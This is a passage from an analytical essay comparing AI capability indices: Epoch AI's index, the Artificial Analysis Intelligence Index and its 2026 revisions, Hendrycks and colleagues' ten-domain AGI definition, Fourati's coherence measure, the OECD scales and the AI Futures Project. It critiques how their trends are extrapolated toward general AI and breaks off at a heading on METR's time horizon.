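Differences between companies suggest that such a comparison would reveal more than one ability. Claude models did better than the index predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, a multimodal test on which Gemini models beat their predictions. Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. One resembles the index, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

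The index is defensible as a summary of progress so far, because most of the variation in models' scores lies along one dimension. A forecaster who wants to know how fast the field is moving may not mind that one company's models program better than another's. The index is less suited to projecting general AI because it is compensatory, meaning that high scores on some tests can offset low scores on others, as in an average.

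Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of these differences. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software engineering indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculate each model's capability from its results in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model at 160, and less well elsewhere. These scores can be noisy because a model needs results on only two benchmarks in a field to receive one.

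However, the separate indices can't show which field is progressing faster, because Epoch AI rescales each one to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If AI had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software between those two models, both indices would still show a gain of 20 points. The indices can show that one company's models have caught up in a field, or that a single model made an unusual jump there. But a forecaster needs other evidence to find the slowest field, which may be the one that delays general AI.

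### What the index leaves out

None of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' list involves controlling a robot. A few test knowledge of the physical world, but only through text, pictures or video. The index could therefore keep rising as before even if robotic grasping, one of the slowest subfields in Hanson's survey, made no progress for ten years, and a breakthrough in robotics wouldn't change it.

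The list also has no speech recognition test, and cybersecurity has so little weight in the general index that Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cybersecurity index. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that it covers only part of economically valuable work. Most of the tests also last minutes or hours, whereas many jobs require people to learn from their mistakes over months.

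Some specialised systems, such as chess engines and programs that control robot arms, can't take four of these benchmarks, so they have no index value. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models that do qualify may score low despite being very good in their own field. The index therefore tracks general-purpose language models. That is reasonable if one of them will become the first general AI, but a system that combined several specialised programs could become general without appearing in the index.

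### A scale without a human level

Many benchmarks have human scores, which could be used to add people to the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent recalculation published on the forum LessWrong, marks several human levels on the chart next to the AI models. But it describes putting people and AI systems on a single axis as "arguably quite objectionable".

People are hard to place on the same scale as AI models because the two find different things hard. Suppose that, based on models' scores, a set of visual puzzles has difficulty 160 and a set of advanced mathematics problems has difficulty 150, both with a slope of 0.1. An ordinary adult might solve 88% of the puzzles and 12% of the mathematics problems. This person's ability would be 180 based on the puzzles and 130 based on the mathematics. A value in between would predict both results badly, and it would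 rise with the share of puzzles in the collection. The recalculation leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which presumably lowers the human levels on its chart.

The official index has no human level and no maximum, and Epoch AI hasn't defined any value as general AI. If the index rose 14 points a year from 174, it would pass 200 in the autumn of 2028. A model at 200 would be 50 points above GPT-5, which is two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It would presumably score close to 100% on nearly every current benchmark. Whether it could do all the cognitive work that people do would depend largely on abilities those benchmarks don't test.

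## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a basket that keeps changing

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas Epoch AI's index comes from a statistical fit that few readers could repeat. Artificial Analysis, the company that publishes the index, runs the tests on language models itself, and VentureBeat reports that developers and business customers watch its rankings closely. The company keeps replacing the tests, which helps people compare current models but makes it very hard to measure progress over several years.

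### What version 5 measures

Version 5 came out in October 2026. It has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the index.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects that last several weeks | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
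| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a computer's command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through the command line | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics research problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for avoiding false answers | 15% | Yes |
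| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% | No |

Tests with secret questions or answers count as private, and they make up 60% of the weight. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points and scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, so HLE-Diamond supplied 6.8 of the 58 points.

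AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a percentage. The rating is based partly on AI judges' comparisons of two models' work. To convert it for the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to the index because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%. Above 2,500, a better rating adds nothing. The company may move these limits as models improve. It also freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, while the rating on its website can keep changing. As the AI researcher Raschka points out, the average of the four category scores can therefore differ slightly from the official total.

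The scoring rule within a test also affects the index. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for each workflow, but no credit if it breaks one of the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% this way in September, but it fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows without a violation. If the index had used the stricter figure, Astra's total would have been about 1.3 points lower.

A model's score also depends on the cost of running it. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while the average cost of a task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Rankings normally show the highest setting, so a new record may partly reflect a bigger budget per task.

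Most of the index is English text. Artificial Analysis tests speech, other languages and visual reasoning separately. The AA-Briefcase projects last for weeks, but models start each task afresh, without their earlier work, so the test can't show whether they learn from experience.

### The revisions of 2026

The index's 2024 forerunner averaged four tests, and Artificial Analysis estimated some of the scores from developers' own claims. By early 2025, Artificial Analysis was using seven tests, none of which is in version 5 unchanged. Turnover has since sped up. Version 4.0 had ten tests in January 2026, but by October Artificial Analysis had dropped six and kept the other four only in revised or harder versions.

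| Version | Date in 2026 | What changed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | January | Three tests replaced | Top score fell from 73 to 50 |
| 4.1 | June | More weight on multi-step work with software tools | GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders, one test updated | Most scores moved by less than a point |
| 4.2 | Early September | Two tests added, one removed | Private share doubled to 40% |
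| 4.3 | September | Two tests replaced | GPT-6 Astra drew level with Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 5.0 | October | Four tests removed, three added | Gap between closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12 |

The January figures come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*. Artificial Analysis had removed tests that the best models had largely mastered and added ones they often failed.

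Headlines about the index can go out of date just as abruptly. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six companies had a model scoring above 50. In September, under version 4.3, only Anthropic and OpenAI had one.

Even a small revision can change the order at the top. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second under version 4.2, with Astra 4 points ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, the company replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the index. Under version 4.3, Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, and Astra's lead over Sol grew to 6 points.

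In August the tests barely changed, but Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade answers on three of them and updated a fourth test. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The top three models had been three points apart in July, so a change of that size could have reordered them.

Artificial Analysis says the revisions make the tests more realistic, reduce saturation, and make it harder for developers to train for the questions. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then released parts of version 5 early because models were improving quickly. These reasons make sense for readers who use the index to choose a current model.

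Outsiders can't check a private test's questions for errors, though, and for AA-Briefcase they have to trust the company that both wrote the test and publishes the ranking.

### Did secrecy widen the gap?

Developers of open models let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. IT之家 reports that the best open model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, but its developer hadn't released the weights yet. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

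IT之家's explanation is that open models had done well by training for public questions, and that private questions removed this advantage. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, where IT之家 describes the gap as most glaring, are both public. Kimi got 37% on HLE-Diamond and Claude Opus 5.5 got 68%, which accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. Kimi also had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public benchmark.

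The totals can't separate the effects of the tests' difficulty, subjects and secrecy, because version 5 changed all three at once. Developers may have had little time to train for HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science because both were new to the index, which would support the explanation. But a better check would compare each model's scores on public and private questions from the same test.

The gap in points is also a poor measure of the gap in time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report, with data up to 1 September, that put open models three points behind on this index and about 4.4 months behind on METR's time horizons. The later 12-point gap doesn't mean they had fallen four times as far behind in time.

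### Joining an old basket to a new one

Economists have a standard way of handling changes like these. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, which statisticians update as people's shopping changes. They price both baskets in the same month and use the ratio of the old index to the new one as a linking factor. If the old index stands at 120 in December and the new one starts at 100 that month, the factor is 120 / 100 = 1.2. If the new index reaches 105 a year later, the linked index stands at 105 × 1.2 = 126.

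Linking two versions of an AI index requires a model with a score on both. Dividing its new score by its old one gives a factor for converting other old scores. Several models have scores under both versions 4.0 and 4.1. The 4.0 scores are in *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the 4.1 scores are in Artificial Analysis' June announcement (2026).

| Model used as the link | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Linking factor | An old score of 40 becomes |
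| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | 0.92 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | 0.85 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | 0.81 | 32.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 0.80 | 31.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | 0.78 | 31.1 |

Rounding in the published scores can't explain a spread this wide. A price index has one old value and one new value in the month of the change, but here every model has its own pair, because the new tests suit some models better than others. Averaging the factors would give a single number, but it might not be right for any particular model.

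Kimi K2.6 scored 2 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro under version 4.0 and 1 point lower under version 4.1. No linking factor can reproduce that reversal, because multiplying every old score by the same factor keeps the models in the same order.

The uncertainty grows with each revision. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 60 to 50, a factor of 0.83, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 59 to 47, a factor of 0.80. A version 4.0 score of 40 converts to 30.6 under version 4.3 using the highest factor for each version change, and to 24.8 using the lowest.

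Suppose the record was 40 eighteen months before a model scored 53 under version 4.3. The record would have risen by 15 or 19 points a year, depending on the link, and at those rates it would reach 90 in another two and a half years or two years, respectively. A half-year difference is tolerable in a forecast of this kind, but it comes from a single summer's revisions, and version 5 followed in October.

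Retesting the old models would avoid the problem, at least for those still available. Globaia, a public dashboard, used the index to chart the race between AI developers until November 2026. It then switched to Epoch AI's index, because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5. A blogger who writes as datamager built an alternative modeled on the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose scores stay comparable when the questions change.

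With version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which covers models released since November 2022. It calculates the new index with a latent-trait model, and IT之家 reports that the design draws on Epoch AI's. The company sensibly keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models and uses the Progress Index to show change over time.

### Projecting an average that can't pass 100

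Keeping the tests fixed would make old and new scores comparable, but scores would again run up against the maximum. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) aims to measure how far companies are from making full use of AI, which requires an estimate of AI capability that rises over time. One trend Barr cites is the rise in scores on the MMLU exam questions from 43% to 93% between 2020 and 2024.

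Barr doesn't use this to predict when general AI will arrive, but the next table shows what would happen if someone did. The score rose from 43% to 93% in four years, which is compound growth of 21% a year. The table extends that rate, and also extends the odds of a right answer, which roughly doubled each year.

| Year | Score growing 21% a year | Odds doubling each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 93% | 93% |
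| 2025 | 113% | 96% |
| 2026 | 137% | 98% |

Both columns fit the two known scores equally well. The first passes 100%, an impossible score, in less than five months. The second never reaches 100%, and its yearly gains shrink even though the odds keep improving at the same pace.

Averaging several tests hides the problem without solving it. Suppose an index of seven domains, where 1.0 means a perfect score in every domain, stood at 0.75 at the end of 2024 and grew by 21% a year. It would pass 1.0 after about a year and a half, in mid-2026. Reaching 1.0 would mean that the systems had perfect scores on these tests, which depends on the tests' difficulty as well as the systems' ability. It would indicate general AI only if the seven domains also covered everything people can do.

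The growth would probably slow well before that. If five of the seven domains scored 0.9 and two scored 0.375, the average would be 0.75. Perfect scores in the five strong domains would raise it only to 0.82, and all further growth would have to come from the two weak ones. The average's past growth rate is a poor guide to how fast those two will improve, since that growth may have come almost entirely from the other five.

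### The claim of 90 by 2029

Blockchain.News' *Artificial Analysis index debated in 2026* (2026), a second-hand and rather thin summary of posts on X, reports that a user named Chris extended the Artificial Analysis index in May 2026. Chris took OpenAI's average gain per release, halved it to be conservative, and kept the pace of releases the same. On this linear projection, a GPT model would reach 90 around 2029. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton who shared the projection, cautioned that the index is better suited to comparing models than to tracking trends.

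OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.5, had 60 points, so the projection requires about 10 points a year. By September, OpenAI's best score was 53. Anyone following only the published number would have concluded that OpenAI had regressed by 7 points in about four months.

Gains within a single version give the opposite impression. GPT-5.6 Sol was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 under version 4.1, and GPT-6 Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol under version 4.3. The total is about 10 points, the gain projected for a full year, in well under half a year. Adding gains from two different sets of tests is a crude form of linking, and the second gain was only 4 points under version 4.2. But even a total of 8 points would be far ahead of the projection.

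Chris's "conservative" rate was therefore probably too slow for a fixed set of tests, but it may be too fast for the index as published. Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models have mastered them, so the top score keeps falling back. It was 73 before version 4.0 and 58 when version 5 came out. If the company continues to do this, the index might not reach 90 even after general AI arrives.

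It's also unclear what a score of 90 would mean. The summary equates it with near-PhD-level performance across the tests, but the index has no human baseline to check this against. One of its tests, GDPval-AA, had a human baseline for a while. In June, when this test of professional tasks had the largest weight in the index, Artificial Analysis set human experts at 1,000 on its rating scale. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818. On an ordinary Elo scale, a lead of that size means judges would prefer the model's work to the expert's about 99% of the time. The judges were AI models, so the result may partly reflect their biases. The company later tied the scale to an AI model instead of human experts, and version 5 dropped the test from the index.

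High scores on some tests can offset low scores on others in the index, so a model could also reach 90 under version 5 by getting perfect scores on eight of the nine tests and solving none of the physics problems on the ninth.

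## A Definition of AGI: an index with the threshold built in

Most of the indices so far start from existing tests or statistics and put off defining general AI. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) had already pointed out that AI's subfields don't map neatly onto human abilities, because their boundaries reflect decades of idiosyncratic decisions by researchers about what to work on. The subfields also overlap, since better machine learning improves language processing too. Even complete data on every subfield therefore wouldn't show how much of human intelligence AI had matched.

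Abilities also have to work together. Brundage's example is a customer service worker, whose job may need both language and perception. Even if one system is impressive at language and another at perception, it may not be possible to combine them in a single system that does the job. He suggested modelling this with a bonus where two abilities strengthen each other and a penalty where combining them reduces performance. He left the size of both to future research.

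Brundage also proposed a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, abilities in the middle and individual tasks at the bottom. Ten years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index with roughly this structure. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them, and scores that level as 100%. Epoch AI's scale and the Artificial Analysis average have no threshold for AGI.

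### Ten domains of ten points

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as a sign of one underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 points. The latest version of their paper gives these scores:

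| Domain | What a system has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Know common facts about science, history, society and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand, write and proofread text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of text, sounds and images during a task | 2 | 4 |
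| Long-term memory storage | Learn new things and retain them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpret and create images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognise speech, rhythm and music, and speak naturally | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. They give on-the-spot reasoning no extra weight, even though it predicts people's performance on many other tests, because that correlation needn't hold for AI systems. They stay agnostic about which abilities matter most and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

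Using a theory of human intelligence solves part of Brundage's problem, because the list no longer depends on how AI researchers divide up their work. But the theory is based on differences between people. An ability that everyone has to about the same degree doesn't show up in such data, even though an AI system might lack it entirely. The paper covers some of these abilities anyway, for example with common-sense questions about dropping a glass bottle on concrete, but following the theory doesn't ensure that it covers them all.

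### How reasoning gets its score

Within each domain, a system earns points for narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has five:

| Ability | Points available | Main test | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on a set of logic questions, which is the human level | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Human-level scores on two tests about what other people know or believe | 2 |
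| Planning | 1 | At least 90% on two planning tests | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning | 0 |

Raven's matrices are puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and picks the missing piece. A system gets no points if its result is below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile, and two from the 90th. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this scoring once to puzzles described in words and once to puzzles shown as pictures, for a maximum of four points.

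The score therefore moves in steps. A system gains nothing by improving from the 51st to the 89th percentile, then gains a point at the 90th. Across ten domains some of these jumps even out, but the trend in any one domain can look flat while systems improve.

The same rule also makes the threshold higher than its name suggests. Full marks on induction require reaching the 90th percentile, which nine out of ten people don't. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. An AI system could outperform most graduates in every domain and still score well below 100%.

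Other parts are more lenient. Top marks in secondary-school exams in any two of physics, chemistry and biology earn full points for science.

The index specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the systems by hand with the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, which makes it harder to do well by training for particular questions. However, graders may disagree, and a new model has no score until someone grades it. Outsiders can't repeat the official induction test because the paper relies on two private sets of puzzles.

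### A line to January 2029

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The score rose 30 points in about 29 months, or 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 41 months, and the score would reach 100% in January 2029.

This projection has a real threshold, but it assumes that the missing points will come as easily as the earlier ones, and the domain scores give little reason to believe that. The next table extends the score in each unfinished domain at that domain's past rate.

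| Domain | Points missing | Full marks at its past rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 4 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | January 2028 |
| Visual processing | 6 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 6 | October 2032 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Never |
| Speed | 7 | Never |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Never |

Three domains had the same score in both models, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If every other domain keeps rising along its own line until it reaches 10, the total is about 74% in January 2029 and stops rising at 77% in October 2032.

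Much of the earlier gain also can't be repeated. Ten of the 30 points came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks. Another ten came from vision and hearing, where scores can still rise. But the version of GPT-4 in the paper couldn't process images or sound, so part of that gain came from adding those inputs, which developers can't do again.

Each date in the table comes from a line through two scores in whole points, so the dates aren't forecasts either. "Never" only means that the two scores were equal, so the line is flat. Memory storage could stay at zero for ten years, or a new method could raise it to 8 in one release. Past scores can't help a forecaster choose between these possibilities, so a forecast needs other evidence, such as research on continual learning.

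### What the memory tests rule out

To test memory storage, the grader gives the system some information, starts a new session, and asks about it later. The system might have to remember the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or still use the Oxford comma a week after a user asked for it. It can't use external tools such as internet search.

Current models work around the problem with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". One is to put everything relevant, such as an entire codebase, into the text that the model processes at once. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. Another is to let the model search a database, which they argue retrieves facts but doesn't give the model any memory of its own experience.

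The ban on tools is reasonable for measuring memory, but more debatable for estimating when general AI will arrive. People rely on notebooks and calendars, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. If a model with a good filing system could do a job for months, its score of zero for memory would matter less to an employer than to a psychologist. But a person with severe amnesia struggles to hold down a job even with a notebook, partly because they have to know what to look up. The 57% total doesn't measure how far external records can replace memory, which is an empirical question.

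### Can knowledge make up for missing memory?

The total is in effect an arithmetic mean, so full marks in mathematics offset a zero in memory storage point for point. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no memory storage could still reach 90%, though it would be functionally impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. It uses the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent p:

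mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score and n is the number of domains. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Scores of 80 and 20 have a geometric mean of 40 and a harmonic mean of 32. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the means for all p between −1 and 1, which avoids having to justify any single value of p.

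| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an average of 58%, one point higher than its score in the latest version of the original paper. On the new measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to general AI, rather than more than half.

A geometric mean that includes a zero is normally zero. Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 by replacing every zero with a tiny floor, one millionth of full marks. No test could detect so small an ability, but the choice of floor still affects the result. A floor of one hundred-thousandth would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 20%.

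A zero score lowers the measure so much that raising that score above zero increases the measure greatly. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% in memory storage and the same as GPT-5 elsewhere. The second and third rows below apply the same formulas to two possible improvements.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
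| 0 points (GPT-5) | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| 1 point | 59% | 50% | about 49% |
| 3 points | 61% | 55% | about 55% |

A single point doubles the measure, and a system could earn it just by sticking to a user's preferences for a week. The next two points together add only about 6 percentage points. The measure correctly reflects a serious gap in GPT-5, but its trend is even harder to extend than the average's because it depends almost entirely on when one domain rises above zero.

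How much a zero should count also depends on the domain. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth averages 90% but scores about 38% on Fourati's measure. That may be fair if the system can't form memories, but it is much less fair if the missing domain is auditory processing, because deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else. Fourati argues that extreme imbalance between abilities is associated with impairment in people, which supports some penalty but not the same one for every domain. A better measure might set a minimum for memory and reasoning and average the rest, although its designers would have to justify their choice of essential domains.

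The penalty also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean of its five parts, and it drops from 70% to 19%. The only part with a zero is the card-sorting game, worth one point out of ten. Auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing. Dividing these abilities further could reveal more zeros. An average hides gaps at every level, but a strict penalty applied at a fine enough level would give nearly any system, and many people, a score close to zero.

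Fourati cites results on other benchmarks as support. GPT-5's 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because the comparison uses a different benchmark for each model and scores depend on how hard a benchmark's makers chose to make it. An easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

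### Nine scales without a total

The OECD avoids the problem of combining domains by not combining them. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales, the AI Capability Indicators, which the organisation published in 2025 as a beta version. Each has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. Experts place the state of the art on each scale, using benchmarks where they exist and their own judgement elsewhere. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings as of November 2024, along with the systems behind them:

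| Domain | Level | Systems behind the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | Large language models |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
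| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Under this rule, a high rating in one domain can't make up for a low rating in another, so it resembles taking the minimum of the nine ratings. But the ratings describe the best of the whole field, not one system. The level 3 rating for creativity is based on AlphaZero, while language models typically reach only level 2. GPT-4o and AIBO share a level in social interaction, even though GPT-4o has a good social memory but no body, and AIBO has a body but much weaker problem-solving skills. In principle, nine separate machines could therefore each reach level 5 on a different scale, which would leave open Brundage's question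 of whether anyone can combine them. The descriptions of level 5 reduce this risk somewhat, because several of them require many abilities at once. Level 5 in problem solving, for example, includes social understanding and knowledge from several professions.

Rating domains separately doesn't stop strengths from hiding weaknesses within a domain, because a system needs only most of the abilities at a level to get that rating. Language models reached a middling level 3 in knowledge, learning and memory because they know so much and can generalise from it, even though they can't learn in real time. Hendrycks and colleagues gave memory storage its own domain, so much the same weakness shows up there as a score of zero for GPT-5.

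The levels also can't support a trend line. The OECD doesn't claim that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Its experts put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones, so current systems were almost bound to land in the middle. The scales also place the same problem at different levels. On the knowledge scale, systems stop making up facts only at level 5, but on the metacognition scale they critically evaluate knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

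The scales do include robots, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't settle where manipulation belongs. The RoboDojo results suggest that robots are limited more by poor control than by poor arms. Control is arguably a cognitive ability, and a system could reach 100% on the ten-domain score without it.

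### What counts as general AI

Definitions of general AI differ in which people they compare AI with and which tasks they count. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes Google DeepMind's levels, which compare AI with people skilled at each task, on the grounds that employers hire specialists rather than random people. "Competent AGI" beats half of those skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" beats 90%. The 2025 update of DeepMind's paper puts current systems below the competent level.

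Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold at the level of a well-educated adult with broad abilities, so a system could pass it and still be worse than a specialist at most specialised jobs. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also reject a purely financial threshold, because a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered such a threshold, defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

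Such wording can move a forecast date by decades. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later.

The later date for occupations is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have taken "every task" to mean a list of technical problems, but "every occupation" may have made them think of surgeons, judges and nursery teachers, and of the laws and customers that would slow their replacement, even though the question was about what machines could do.

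Brundage's integration problem suggests another explanation. He cites the economist David Autor on "bundling", in which one worker provides several services at once, such as delivering food and chatting with the customer. A researcher who expects separate machines for separate tasks might reasonably expect to wait much longer for one machine that does them all together. The OECD (2026) has since compared its nine scales with what occupations require, and found that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that a smaller gap between AI's capabilities and an occupation's requirements means more exposure, but that the OECD doesn't intend the measure to predict job losses.

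The dates of 2029, 2047 and 2116 are therefore estimates for different events. The first is for a system with the measured cognitive abilities of a very proficient adult, regardless of what it costs to run or whether it can do physical work. The other two also require machines to do physical work, and to do it more cheaply than people. A forecaster could accept the first date along with either of the others, but the order of the last two is contradictory.

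## The AI Futures Project: from trends to a date

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, extends measured trends all the way to a date. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to far surpassing people within a single year. That timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the group began writing, as his co-author recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). (A forecaster's median is the date that they think an event is as likely to beat as to miss.)

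The AI Futures Project's first threshold is an automated coder, and general AI comes later. The milestones below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates to the model.

| Milestone | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
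| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder needn't do everything a software engineer does, because the company only has to be worse off without its AI than without its engineers. The third milestone is the closest to general AI, though it requires much more than matching a well-educated adult, the standard in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

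### How the model reaches a date

The project's model runs on effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles without a single new chip. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Project the growth of effective compute from trends in computing power and research staff, plus the help that AI gives the researchers.
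2. Estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.
3. Find the date at which the first figure reaches the second.

The second step is the hard one because nobody has built an automated coder. The forecasters use anchors, which are measured trends that they extend to the level they would expect an automated coder to reach. The December 2025 model relied on METR's time horizon. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two more anchors, which are how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

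### METR's time horizon

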